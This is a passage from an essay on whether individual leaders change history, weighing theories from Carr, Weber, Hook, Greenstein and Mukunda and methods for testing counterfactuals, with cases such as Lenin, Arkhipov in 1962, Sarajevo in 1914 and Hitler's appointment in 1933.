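The British historian E. H. Carr argued in lectures at Cambridge in 1961 that a great man is both a product of social forces and an agent who helps to create them. He thought Cromwell and Lenin were more creative than Napoleon and Bismarck because they had helped to build the forces that carried them to power, while Napoleon and Bismarck used forces that already existed.

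Almost everyone is both a product and an agent of society to some degree, so the general statement is hard to dispute but settles little. Carr had little patience for asking what would have happened without a given person, but his distinction between the two kinds of leader raises a difficulty for Engels, who assumed that the role exists before somebody fills it. If Cromwell helped to create the army that made him powerful, a substitute might have had no such army to lead.

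Of these authors, Tolstoy gave individuals the least influence. He called great men "labels" that give a name to an event and have hardly any other connection with it. He also thought that people become less free as they rise in society, because each of their actions is bound up with more people's lives, and so he called a king "history's slave". One of his reasons was that if free will could influence events, history could have no laws and so could not be a science, just as there could be no astronomy if a free force moved the planets. This does not show that individuals have little influence, because a ruler's decision may have causes and still have large effects. Similarly, a small collision can knock an asteroid off course, and astronomers can still predict its new path.

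The others allowed individuals more influence. Spencer accepted that a capable leader was all-important in early societies, whose histories consisted of little but war, but he thought it a mistake to believe the same of modern societies, where new institutions and habits develop without any king having planned them. Braudel said little about whether individuals were replaceable. In his three-part scheme, individuals can affect events, but events are not the most important part of history. Engels thought that which person filled a role, and when, was an accident. Plekhanov went further and held that influential people can change the individual features of events and some of their consequences, though not the general trend.

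Plekhanov accepted that one person's actions could have large consequences. In 1761, during the Seven Years' War, Austrian and Russian troops surrounded Frederick the Great of Prussia in Silesia. The Russian general, Buturlin, faced him for twenty days and then withdrew most of his troops. Plekhanov accepted that a more resolute general might have changed the history of Prussia. He also accepted that Madame de Pompadour, the mistress of Louis XV, made France's defeat in the same war more likely by protecting an incompetent general, Soubise, even after the public had turned against him.

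Plekhanov explained Pompadour's influence by the way France was organised. The French were furious about Soubise but could not remove him, because the king appointed whom he liked and Pompadour had influence over the king. Plekhanov wrote that if the king's cook had been the one with a weakness for women, the weakness would have had no historical significance. On Plekhanov's account, a country's institutions determine how much harm one person's faults can do, so a structural theory can also predict where individuals will matter most. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, finds Plekhanov unconvincing on free will but more insightful on how much individual actions explain.

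## The case that individuals matter under certain conditions

Proponents of great-man and structural explanations agree that individuals and circumstances both matter, but that claim fits any possible course of events. This middle position becomes a theory only when someone specifies, before the outcome is known, which people in which circumstances will make a large difference. Plekhanov had the beginnings of such a theory when he traced Madame de Pompadour's influence to the king's freedom to appoint whom he liked. Later writers have proposed more general conditions.

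### Charisma and bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber described three grounds for authority in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. People may obey a king because custom requires it, a tax inspector because the law gives inspectors certain powers, or a prophet because they believe he has extraordinary gifts. Weber called this last kind of authority *charismatic*.

Charisma in this sense depends on the followers believing in the leader's gifts, whether or not the gifts are real. The leader has to keep proving them through miracles, victories or prosperity, and may lose the followers if the successes stop. Weber thought such leaders tend to appear in times of distress. Because the followers are loyal to a person and not to an office, the leader can break rules that bind everyone else, and a deputy who takes over cannot count on the same loyalty. Followers often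 try to make the authority last by attaching it to a family or an office. For example, when a church's priests draw their authority from ordination, it matters much less who any particular priest is.

Bureaucracy restrains rulers because trained officials follow written rules and know more about their work than the minister in charge. Weber's example was Bismarck, who found after his dismissal in 1890 that the ministries he had dominated for decades carried on as if a machine part had been replaced. But Weber also observed that an invading army can use a country's civil service after replacing a few top officials. A bureaucracy can therefore obstruct a ruler, but it also greatly increases the power of a ruler who controls it.

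Bismarck was easy to replace in routine administration but hard to replace in diplomacy. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) points out that most German officials were hostile to the Tsar, but Bismarck saw the danger of alienating Russia. Within months of his dismissal, his successors let Germany's secret treaty with Russia lapse.

### Eventful and event-making men

Sidney Hook's *The Hero in History* (1943) distinguished two kinds of people who change the course of events. One is the *eventful man*, who happens to be in a position where his act is decisive. Hook's example was the Dutch boy in the story who saves a town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke, which almost any passer-by could have done. A 1945 review in *The Spectator* gave the example of the Roman emperor Constantine, whose conversion to Christianity had vast effects. The reviewer thought Constantine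 had acted for imperial reasons and lacked a hero's stature.

An *event-making man* changes events through exceptional intelligence, will or judgement. Hook compared history to a road that sometimes forks. The eventful man comes to a fork, while the event-making man's abilities help to create the fork and raise the odds that the branch he chooses will succeed. Either man can change events only when more than one path is open to his society.

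Hook's distinction is about where a person's influence comes from, not how replaceable the person was. Constantine may have had ordinary abilities, but another emperor might have kept persecuting Christians. The boy at the dyke was replaceable because other passers-by would also have wanted to stop the flood, whereas two emperors may want different things.

Hook used the Russian Revolution as his test case. He thought the revolution of February 1917, which overthrew the Tsar while Lenin was in Switzerland, was inevitable, but he argued that the October Revolution would not have happened without Lenin. When Lenin returned in April, leading Bolsheviks in Petrograd, including Kamenev and Stalin, were offering the new Provisional Government conditional support. Lenin demanded that the party oppose the government, and won it over within weeks. In the autumn he pressed for an immediate uprising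 and threatened to resign from the Central Committee when his colleagues hesitated. On 10 October, by the Russian calendar, the committee voted ten to two for an uprising.

None of Lenin's likely replacements seems able to have done the same. Kamenev and Zinoviev cast the two votes against the uprising. Trotsky wanted an uprising, but he had joined the Bolsheviks only that summer and did not have Lenin's authority over them. Lenin had also spent years building the party he led, so he fits Hook's description of an event-making man.

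This is good evidence that the Bolsheviks would not have seized power that autumn without Lenin. It is weaker evidence that Russia would have avoided radical government, since the Provisional Government was losing support and a coalition of socialist parties might have replaced it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that if October depended on one man, it was a matter of chance, which contradicts the Leninist doctrine of historical necessity. That objection to the doctrine is fair, though chance explains only part of what happened. Lenin was lucky that the German government let him cross its territory to reach Petrograd, but what he did there followed from aims he had held for years.

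### Greenstein's two questions

In *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967), the American political scientist Fred Greenstein separated two easily confused questions. *Action dispensability* concerns whether the outcome would have been different if the person had not acted, and *actor dispensability* concerns whether somebody else in the same position would have acted differently. Someone's personal qualities change an outcome only if the answer to both questions is yes. In the story of the Dutch boy who plugs a leaking dike, the town needed the act, but another boy could have done it. Conversely, a member of parliament may cast a vote that no colleague would have cast, but the vote doesn't change the outcome if the bill passes by a margin of two hundred.

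Greenstein argued that one act is more likely to change the outcome if the situation is unstable and the actor is well placed within it and has unusual strengths or weaknesses. Whether another person would have acted differently depends more on how clearly the situation points to one course of action. People's actions vary more when a problem is new or complicated, when the signals conflict, when people lack shared training, and when nobody will punish them for departing from expectations. For example, two people who have never seen a fire may respond less alike than two firefighters who have practised a drill.

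A crisis makes a situation unstable, so one decision can have large effects, but it may also leave a leader only one sensible choice. If an army crosses the border, almost any government will order its troops to resist. Historians who assume that individuals matter more in every crisis consider how large a decision's effects were but overlook whether another leader would have made the same decision.

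Greenstein also warned that skilled leaders can make their surroundings more or less stable. An analyst who treats them as fixed will therefore underestimate leaders like Hook's event-making man.

### Room to act

Byman and Pollack objected to a tendency in international relations to leave leaders out. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist in the field, had argued that human nature does not change and so cannot explain why nations are sometimes at war and sometimes at peace. Byman and Pollack replied that personalities vary a great deal, so differences between leaders could help explain the variation. They proposed that leaders matter most when power is concentrated in one person's hands, when the pressures on a government conflict or are ambiguous, and when circumstances are changing fast.

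Their opening example shows the effect of concentrated power. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her heir, Peter III, idolised Frederick the Great. He made peace at once and ordered the Russian armies home. The diplomat Friedrich von Gentz later wrote of the Russian emperor, "What he dreams of at night he can carry out in the morning." Peter's wife Catherine soon overthrew him, but she did not resume the war.

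Byman and Pollack illustrate the effect of conflicting pressures with Margaret Thatcher's response to Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Foreign Office advised against provocation, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the Treasury worried about the cost. Slightly more than half of the opinion polls before the fighting suggested that the public did not think the islands were worth British casualties. Byman and Pollack conclude that Britain might well have negotiated under another prime minister. Two senior ministers who might have succeeded her, Francis Pym and William Whitelaw, urged compromise, which supports the claim. But the head of the navy told Thatcher that a task force could and should sail, and an angry House of Commons would have made it hard for any prime minister to do nothing. Another leader might have sent the ships and then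 accepted a settlement before they fought.

The British historian Ian Kershaw proposed similar conditions in *Personality and Power* (2022), which studies twelve European leaders of the twentieth century, from Lenin to Helmut Kohl. He argues that individuals have the most scope during or just after a great upheaval, when the old structures of rule have broken down. Concentrated power increases a leader's impact, often with terrible results, and democracy limits that impact more than any other system. He adds that the way leaders take and consolidate power affects how much they can do later, and that even dictators depend on the generals, officials and party bosses beneath them. In his view, war also places inescapable military constraints on powerful leaders.

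The Iranian leader Ayatollah Khomeini fits both parts of Kershaw's account. According to Byman and Pollack, Iran had won back its territory from Iraq by 1982, but Khomeini kept fighting until 1988 because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. His charisma let him ignore other leading Iranians who opposed the war. He gave in only when Iran's armies collapsed along the front.

Kershaw chose leaders because they had been important, and Byman and Pollack admit that they worked mainly from cases of war. Their examples therefore have the usual weakness of cases chosen in hindsight.

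### Leaders who escaped vetting

In *Indispensable* (2012), the American political scientist Gautam Mukunda argued that whether an individual leader is likely to matter depends on how they reached power, which an observer can check before the leader has done anything. In his account, political parties, armies and companies usually promote people through a long series of posts, and those already in charge drop candidates who seem extreme or unreliable. The survivors tend to resemble one another, so it makes little difference which of them reaches the top. Mukunda called such leaders *filtered*. An *unfiltered* leader arrives by another route, such as inheritance, a coup, an assassination or a sudden rise in popularity, and may have qualities that the usual process would have screened out.

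Suppose a party's members score anywhere from 0 to 100 for willingness to take risks, with every score equally common, and vetting removes everyone below 45 or above 55. Two random vetted leaders will differ by about 3 points on average, while an unvetted leader will differ by about 25 from the vetted one who would otherwise have had the job. The theory predicts that the difference is likely to be larger with an unvetted leader, but not whether that leader will be better or worse.

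Mukunda's main example of a successful outsider is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress before he became president. His chief rival for the Republican nomination in 1860 was William Seward, a former governor of New York and an experienced senator. As Lincoln's secretary of state, Seward urged him to give up Fort Sumter, the federal fort whose bombardment began the Civil War. This is some evidence of what Seward, the likely president in Lincoln's place, would have done.

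Mukunda also compared American presidents and found that historians were more likely to rank unfiltered ones near the top or bottom. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rankings measure reputation, not how differently a replacement would have governed. Voters may also turn to outsiders when the country is already in trouble, and a president in a crisis has more chances to look either great or terrible.

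### Difference, discretion and reach

Taken together, these conditions mean that a person's effect grows with how differently the likely replacement would have chosen, how much discretion the position allows, and how far the choice spreads and how long it lasts. Mukunda's theory mainly concerns how the replacement would have differed. Byman, Pollack and Kershaw focus mostly on discretion, and Weber's account of bureaucracy helps explain how far a choice can spread.

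The three factors multiply. Suppose that two possible finance ministers would set the army's budget £10 billion a year apart if each could decide alone, but their coalition partners allow only a fifth of that difference. The choice of minister then changes spending by £2 billion a year. The total effect is £2 billion if the next government reverses the decision after one year, and £20 billion if the decision lasts ten years. If any factor is zero, because the ministers agree, or have no influence, or nobody carries out their orders, the choice makes no difference.

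Leaders can sometimes add to the structural pressures that later leaders face. Byman and Pollack describe how Kaiser Wilhelm II's decision to build a large fleet created a coalition of industrialists and naval officers who then made it hard for Germany to back away from its rivalry with Britain.

### Arkhipov in 1962

Peter III ruled an empire, but someone with much less authority can also have a large effect. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were out of contact with Moscow and exhausted by heat and bad air. In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov,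 wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov refused.

The evidence for this story is limited and comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a radio-intelligence officer on board, who gave his account decades later. In Orlov's account, Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but he calmed down after talking to both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. There was no formal vote. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order, and accounts differ on whether a captain was allowed to fire without permission from Moscow. In 1997, Arkhipov himself described a danger that arose after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft shone searchlights on it and fired close by, and he thought a startled commander might have dived and concluded that he was at war.

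How much Arkhipov mattered depends mostly on what would have happened without him. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and could have sailed on one of the other three boats. In that case, probably nobody would have taken his place on B-59, and Savitsky would have had only Maslennikov to consult. Arkhipov's presence was decisive if Savitsky would otherwise have fired, but it changed little if Savitsky would have calmed down anyway or Maslennikov would have persuaded him not to fire.

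The other two factors are easier to judge. Whatever their orders said, officers who could not reach Moscow had a great deal of practical discretion if they were physically able to fire. Firing could also have had very far-reaching effects, because the United States might have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that Savitsky would have fired without Arkhipov, and a 50% chance that firing would have led to nuclear war. If Arkhipov's presence ruled out a launch, it would then have lowered the risk of nuclear war that day by ten percentage points. The evidence does not support the popular story, in which Savitsky would almost certainly have fired without Arkhipov.

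In Hook's terms, Arkhipov looks like an eventful man. He did not create the situation, though his conduct during a reactor accident on another submarine the year before is often said to have given him unusual authority. Soviet commanders had sent nuclear torpedoes to sea with poor communications, and the American navy was using explosives as signals. Because of those decisions, one officer's temper could affect the whole world. With a hundred such encounters, each carrying a 1% chance of a launch, the chance of at least one launch would be about 63%. Halving either the number of encounters or the risk in each would lower it to about 39%.

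### Whether any result could refute the theory

Critics can fairly object that the middle position can explain any case after the fact. If a leader transformed a country, a defender can say that circumstances were fluid, and if the leader achieved nothing, that they were rigid. Greenstein saw this problem and warned that the fact that one person changed a situation is not enough to show that it was open to change.

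Byman and Pollack's argument is vulnerable to this objection. They say that individuals matter most where institutions are weak, but also that an exceptionally charismatic leader can overcome strong institutions, and that individuals still matter when institutions restrain them. With so many exceptions, almost no case could count against their argument. Weber's idea of charisma can have the same problem if the only evidence that leaders had it is that people obeyed them.

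The remedy is to measure the conditions before looking at the results. A researcher could compare the records and stated aims of a leader and the runner-up as they stood before the leader took office. The researcher could measure discretion by counting the people whose consent the leader needs to declare war, pass a budget or dismiss a general, and reach by how many people the office commands and how hard it would be for a successor to reverse a decision. Cases should be chosen without regard to results, for example by studying leaders who lost office by chance. Studies of leaders who died unexpectedly, which have found larger effects in autocracies, come close to this design.

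Suppose someone scored two hundred changes of leader in this way and then measured how much policy shifted after each. The theory predicts much larger policy shifts among the fifty with the highest scores than among the fifty with the lowest. It would fail if the shifts were about the same size in both groups. Large shifts in both would favour the great-man position, and small shifts in both would favour the structural one.

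Mikhail Gorbachev, one of Kershaw's twelve leaders, shows where Mukunda's theory is weak, although one case cannot refute a theory about probabilities. Gorbachev rose through the Soviet Communist Party over some thirty years before its top leaders chose him in 1985. By Mukunda's reasoning, he should have governed much as his rivals would have. Instead he introduced contested elections and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. Mukunda could reply that the party's vetting had missed what made Gorbachev different. To keep that reply from being ad hoc, he would need a way to tell in advance which kinds of vetting miss such people.

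## How claims about what would have happened are tested

Nobody can observe the Soviet Union under one of Gorbachev's rivals, and some historians conclude that it is pointless to ask what such a rival would have done. E. H. Carr called questions of this kind a "parlour game". He thought they appealed to losers, such as people who had suffered from the Bolshevik victory and enjoyed imagining better outcomes. He compared them to students with poor marks who like to think that exams are a lottery. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott had very different politics but agreed with Carr. He granted that Christianity might never have become central to European civilisation if St Paul's enemies had killed him at Damascus, but he thought that anyone who reasons this way has stopped doing history.

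Carr's remark about losers concerns why people ask what would have happened, but a wishful claim can still be true. Winners also have a motive to believe their victory was inevitable.

Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, raised more substantial objections in *Altered Pasts* (2014). He argued that historians work by rules of evidence, and that there is little or no evidence about events that never happened. He thought many counterfactuals give individual politicians an imaginary power to overturn massive historical forces, and that long-range speculations skip too many steps. Historians, he wrote, prefer to keep adding causes until an event is *overdetermined*, meaning it would still have happened if one of the causes had been missing.

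That last claim is itself a counterfactual. In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of the book, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that historians who say one thing caused another are also making a claim about what would have happened without it. Evans calls the stormtroopers' growing violence the "key factor" in the rise of Nazism, which implies that the Nazis might not have come to power without it. Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that Carr also relied on a counterfactual when he wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. Evans replies that historians rarely call a cause necessary and prefer to say "probably", but a claim about what would probably have happened is still a counterfactual.

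Researchers with many cases can partly avoid imagining alternatives by comparing countries where a supposed cause was present with countries where it was absent, but some events, such as the First World War, happened only once. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observes that political scientists with few cases routinely test a causal claim by imagining the same case without the cause. Even a large statistical comparison depends on an assumption about what would have happened if the omitted factors had been different.

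Evans's objection about evidence is therefore best taken as a call for standards. Niall Ferguson, the British historian who edited *Virtual History*, proposed a strict standard, which was to consider only alternatives that people at the time considered, as shown by documents they left. He reasoned that nobody in the past knew how events would end, so historians can't understand a decision without knowing what other outcomes the decision-makers had in mind. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) liked the rule because it seemed potentially rigorous.

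Lebow, an American political scientist, objects that the rule excludes accidents, impulsive acts, illness and bad weather, and favours elites who wrote down their thoughts. This is a serious drawback for studying individual agency, because a leader's sudden death is often the clearest way to test whether the leader mattered, and few governments leave a record of having considered it.

### Six criteria

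In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria that allow more alternatives than Ferguson's rule does. These criteria can be applied to the claim that the Cold War would have lasted much longer without Gorbachev.

A claim such as "without Gorbachev, the Cold War would have lasted much longer" should clearly specify both the change and the outcome. "Without Gorbachev" could mean that he was never born, that he died in 1984, or that he lost the contest for the leadership in March 1985. "Lasted much longer" could mean that Soviet troops would still have been occupying East Germany in 1995, or only that the two superpowers would have signed fewer treaties.

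The imagined change should also alter as little of history as possible. If Gorbachev had died in a car crash in 1984, the Soviet economy, the war in Afghanistan and the other members of the Politburo would at first have been the same. Lebow similarly argues that, to imagine the 1980s without Ronald Reagan, it is better to suppose that the bullet John Hinckley fired in 1981 lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to invent a complicated story in which Reagan loses the 1980 election. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the superpowers would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. This requires a far larger change, because a world without those weapons needs a different history of physics. Lebow calls such cases *miracle counterfactuals*. He thinks they are useful for examining the logic of a theory, even though they could not have happened.

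A third criterion is whether the claim is consistent with everything else its premise requires. Suppose that Gorbachev lives but the Politburo chooses Grigory Romanov, the former party chief of Leningrad. A majority of the Politburo would have had to favor Romanov, and its members would have gone on shaping policy after the vote. If reform then failed, those colleagues might have been the cause, not Romanov. Supposing that Gorbachev died in the car crash avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a different Politburo.

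The steps from the change to the outcome should fit known facts, by which Tetlock and Belkin mean well-established statistical patterns. The historian Jay Winter met this standard when he estimated how many British men of each age the First World War killed. He took death rates from prewar life insurance records, projected what the rates would have been in 1914–18 if peace had continued, and compared the projected rates with the actual ones. His counterfactual is convincing because he had a decade of peacetime rates to project from. Nobody has comparable data on Soviet leaders, but a researcher can study the careers and stated views of Gorbachev's possible replacements, as Lebow recommends.

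The same steps should fit well-supported theory. This is probably the least helpful of the six criteria in a dispute between great-man and structural explanations, because each side can use its own theory to reject the other's counterfactuals. Theories of international politics are also easy to adjust after events. Lebow complains that several scholars whose theories had not predicted a peaceful end to the Cold War later described it as almost inevitable under those theories.

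The last criterion, testable implications, involves checking what else should be in the record if the reasoning is right. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 because he doubted Kennedy's resolve, and would not have sent them if Kennedy had acted more firmly in earlier crises. If so, Soviet sources should show that Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak. According to Lebow, evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggests the opposite, that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he feared Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would order the navy to stop any ships carrying them. Documents and interviews can therefore count against a counterfactual even though it concerns something that never happened.

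A claim can satisfy most of these criteria and still be improbable if it has many steps. Ferguson has suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. According to Lebow, this would require Germany to defeat France and then Russia, organise the continent in a way that benefits other nations, win their acceptance, want no further wars, and become liberal. If each of these six steps had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 12% chance.

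Lebow is less strict with a chain of causes he favors. In 1572 the Duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army in the Netherlands, fell ill. His inexperienced son took over and refused to let the town of Haarlem surrender on terms, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. Philip II blamed England for supporting the Dutch and sent the Armada, whose defeat opened North America to settlers from northern Europe. Lebow concludes that a continent may have been lost "for want of aspirin". The early steps are plausible, but anyone who claims that the United States would not exist if the duke had stayed healthy also has to show that nothing else would have prolonged the revolt, provoked the Armada or brought the settlers.

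### How history might return to its course

A *second-order counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened later as a result of the first change. People often use one to argue that history would have returned to its original course. For example, if Gorbachev had died in 1984, a failing economy might have forced Romanov into similar reforms by 1990. Structural explanations of particular events depend on claims like this, such as Engels's claim that another general would have taken power in France if Napoleon had been missing.

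Claims about what would have happened need to meet the same standards as any other claim. Someone who says that a reform would have come anyway should be able to name the people who would have introduced it, give a rough date, and point to evidence that they were considering it. A claim that some unspecified alternative would have emerged is too vague to test.

Leaving out second-order effects causes errors too. In *The Pity of War* (1998), Ferguson suggested that Germany might have felt safe enough to avoid war in 1914 if it had adopted General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow replies that France and Russia would have responded. If each had added only half as many men, the German generals would have been no safer. The plan also fails Ferguson's own rule, because the German chancellor never seriously considered it.

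### If Franz Ferdinand had left Sarajevo alive

On 28 June 1914, several young Bosnian conspirators waited in Sarajevo for Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. One of them threw a bomb at his car and missed. Later that morning the procession took a wrong turn, and the archduke's car stopped close to another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later, with German support. By 4 August, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war.

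We can easily imagine the drivers keeping to the planned route. This change is small and clear, and it leaves everything else in Europe that morning as it was. Historians disagree about how much it would have altered later events.

Lebow argues that the war was highly contingent. He thinks German leaders risked war that July for several reasons, an important one being that they thought they had to support Austria-Hungary, and Franz Ferdinand's murder made this seem urgent. The murder also removed a powerful opponent of war in Vienna. Evans (2014), in *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives! A World Without World War I*, a review of a later book by Lebow, recalls a lunch with the archduke's grandson, who was sure there would have been no war if his grandfather had lived. The grandson is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports his view. The Austrian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf,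 called for war with Serbia about twenty-five times in 1913 alone, and Franz Ferdinand usually opposed him because he feared a war with Russia.

The assassination therefore gave Vienna a reason for war and killed someone who would have argued against it. A different counterfactual can separate these two effects. General Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, was in the same car, and Princip later said he had meant to shoot Potiorek too. If Princip had killed only Potiorek, Austria-Hungary would still have had a grievance against Serbia, but Franz Ferdinand would have been alive to urge restraint. If war would have followed anyway, Franz Ferdinand's opinions mattered little; otherwise, he was hard to replace, since no one else of his rank was arguing for peace.

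The structural case starts from alliances, armaments and mobilisation plans. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia, so a quarrel between Vienna and Saint Petersburg could easily draw in all four. Germany, France and Russia were all enlarging their armies, and Russia expected to complete its programme in about 1917. Germany's Schlieffen Plan required its army to defeat France before Russia finished its slower mobilisation, so German generals could not safely wait once Russia began to mobilise. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chances of winning were getting worse every year. On this view, Europe was so close to war that some other quarrel in the Balkans would have started one if the quarrel over Sarajevo had not.

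Both sides can cite the crises of the previous decade, over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Dangerous quarrels were frequent, but the great powers settled every one of these crises without fighting each other, even though France and Russia had been allies since 1894 and Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1879. The alliances were therefore not enough on their own to cause a war between the great powers. Defenders of the structural case can reply that the arms race had made Europe more dangerous by 1914, so the earlier crises are a poor guide to the one that year.

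Both sides can accept that war would not have broken out in August 1914 if the archduke had gone home safely. They disagree about how dangerous the following years would have been. Suppose there was a 15% chance of a general war in each year after 1914. The chance of war within ten years would have been about 80% if that risk had lasted the whole decade, but about 39% if it had disappeared after three years.

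Lebow, in a separate study of 1914, argued that the danger would have passed quite soon, because by about 1917 Russia could have mobilised too quickly for the Schlieffen Plan to work and Germany would have had to plan for defence. Russia's faster mobilisation also supports the opposite conclusion, because German leaders who expected to be unable to win in 1917 had a reason to fight in 1915 or 1916. The evidence from before the assassination is mixed. The German chief of staff, Moltke, favoured an early war in December 1912 and was still pressing for one in the spring of 1914, but the government did not start one. It seems the generals were willing to fight but the civilian leaders needed an occasion.

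We can therefore be fairly confident that the war of August 1914 depended on the assassination, but much less confident that Europe would otherwise have stayed at peace until 1924. A later war might also have taken a different form. If Germany had no longer planned to attack through Belgium, for example, Britain would have had less reason to join in. Sarajevo is better evidence of contingency than of the power of individuals, because the wrong turn did not depend on anyone's character. Franz Ferdinand's opposition to war did depend on his character, but it is hard to tell how much it would have achieved had he lived.

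### Running 1914 again

Some researchers have tried to replace imagination with computer simulations, which can repeat a history many times with one change. In the 1990s, the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman used one to test the theory that states always combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, which implies that a single dominant power should rarely emerge. According to Lebow, dominant powers appeared regularly in Cederman's simulations, even under conditions that should have favoured the theory. Such a result can show that a conclusion does not follow from a theory's assumptions, but not what would have happened in Europe, because the simulated states are far simpler than real ones.

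Language models can play more detailed roles. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), Wenyue Hua and colleagues had language models act for the countries in several historical wars, including the First World War, and examined which triggers and conditions led to fighting. This method does well on Tetlock and Belkin's first two criteria because the researcher can change one event and rerun the simulation with everything else unchanged.

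Simulating the 1914 crisis with a language model does badly on testable implications. The model learns from books written by people who knew that war broke out, so its decisions may repeat historians' hindsight. Disguising the countries' names is only a partial remedy, because the model could still recognise the crisis from details such as the murder of an empire's heir. If war breaks out in ninety of a hundred runs, that result describes the model's behaviour, and the historical probability may be very different. A fairer test would use crises that began after the model's training data ended. A model that predicted which of those led to war would deserve more trust about 1914, but not a great deal, because governments today differ from those of 1914.

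### How experts judge near misses

Most counterfactual claims about leaders still depend on the judgement of historians and political scientists. That judgement can be distorted by *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how the war ended judged that outcome to have been more probable than other readers did.

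Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied whether experts on world politics have similar difficulties. They surveyed how strongly each expert believed in general laws of international politics, such as the theory that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, and how much the expert liked explanations that settle a question. They then asked about near misses, in which a small change might have led to a very different outcome. Experts who scored high on both measures were more likely to reject the near misses that threatened their existing explanations. Lebow adds that the experts most committed to theory were also the most likely to use second-order counterfactuals to argue that history would have returned to its course.

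This pattern means that an expert's verdict on a near miss is often not independent evidence for the expert's theory. Those experts could still be right. If nuclear deterrence works as well as its supporters think, they are right to doubt that the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war.

Tetlock and Lebow also ran an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis with three groups of experts. One group only judged how likely a peaceful ending had been at each stage of the crisis. A second group also read about three points at which events might have gone differently, and a third read about the same points along with arguments that each alternative was plausible. Both groups that read about the alternatives judged the outcome less certain than the first group did.

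The wording of the question also affected the experts' answers. They estimated, day by day, how likely some peaceful ending had become and how likely all the more violent endings still were. The two answers should add up to 100%, so an expert who thought peace was 80% likely on a given day should have given the violent endings 20%. But experts saw substantially more uncertainty when the question was about the violent endings.

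Imagining alternatives may correct hindsight bias, but it can also lead people to overestimate how likely those alternatives were. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance to all violent endings together. Asked separately about an American invasion of Cuba, a Soviet move against Berlin and an accidental nuclear launch, the same expert may give each of them 15%, for a total of 45% if only one can come first, because each story seems more likely once its details are in view. Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put more effort into exploring alternatives run a greater risk of giving too much probability to too many of them. In an earlier experiment that Lebow describes, people who had read about possible events in a patient's later life thought those events more likely than other people did, even after learning that the stories were invented.

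Both kinds of error affect judgements about individuals. A structural historian who says that any leader would have done the same may be applying a theory rather than weighing the evidence about the leader's likely replacement. A biographer who has spent ten years on one person's decisions has imagined many alternatives in detail, and may overestimate how easily each could have happened. An expert's verdict therefore deserves more weight when it goes against the expert's own theory, as when Plekhanov, a Marxist, accepted that a more resolute Russian general might have changed the history of Prussia.

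Consulting more experts helps only if they hold different theories. Researchers can also ask each expert how likely the actual outcome was and, separately, how likely the alternatives were, then ask for a revision if the answers add up to more than 100%. The revised answers will be consistent but could still be wrong. Checking them requires evidence about the particular people who might have taken the leader's place, such as what they wrote, how they voted, and what they did when they had the chance.

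## Whether the Second World War needed Hitler

"The Second World War" is too broad an outcome to test because it covers several events with different causes. Five of them need separate answers: an authoritarian government in Germany, a limited war to change Germany's eastern border, a general European war starting between 1939 and 1941, a war of annihilation against the Soviet Union, and the murder of Europe's Jews. Someone can consistently believe that without Hitler, Germany would still have become a dictatorship but the Holocaust would not have happened.

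Japan's war in China had its own causes. Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931, when Hitler was still in opposition, and full-scale war followed in July 1937 after a clash near Beijing. German officers were advising the Chinese army at the time.

The verdicts also depend on when the counterfactual removes Hitler and who replaces him. In January 1933 a very small change would have kept him from power, because President Hindenburg had already refused twice to make him chancellor and could have refused again.

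### An authoritarian government

The American historian Henry Ashby Turner studied that month in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996). The Nazis had won 37% of the vote in July 1932 but only 33% in November. Turner wrote, as quoted by HistoryNet, that a month before taking office Hitler "had appeared finished". In December, Hitler told Joseph Goebbels that he would shoot himself if the party fell apart. Then Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who detested his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher, proposed a coalition with Hitler as chancellor and himself as deputy. Hindenburg disliked Hitler but listened to Papen, and on 30 January he appointed Hitler chancellor.

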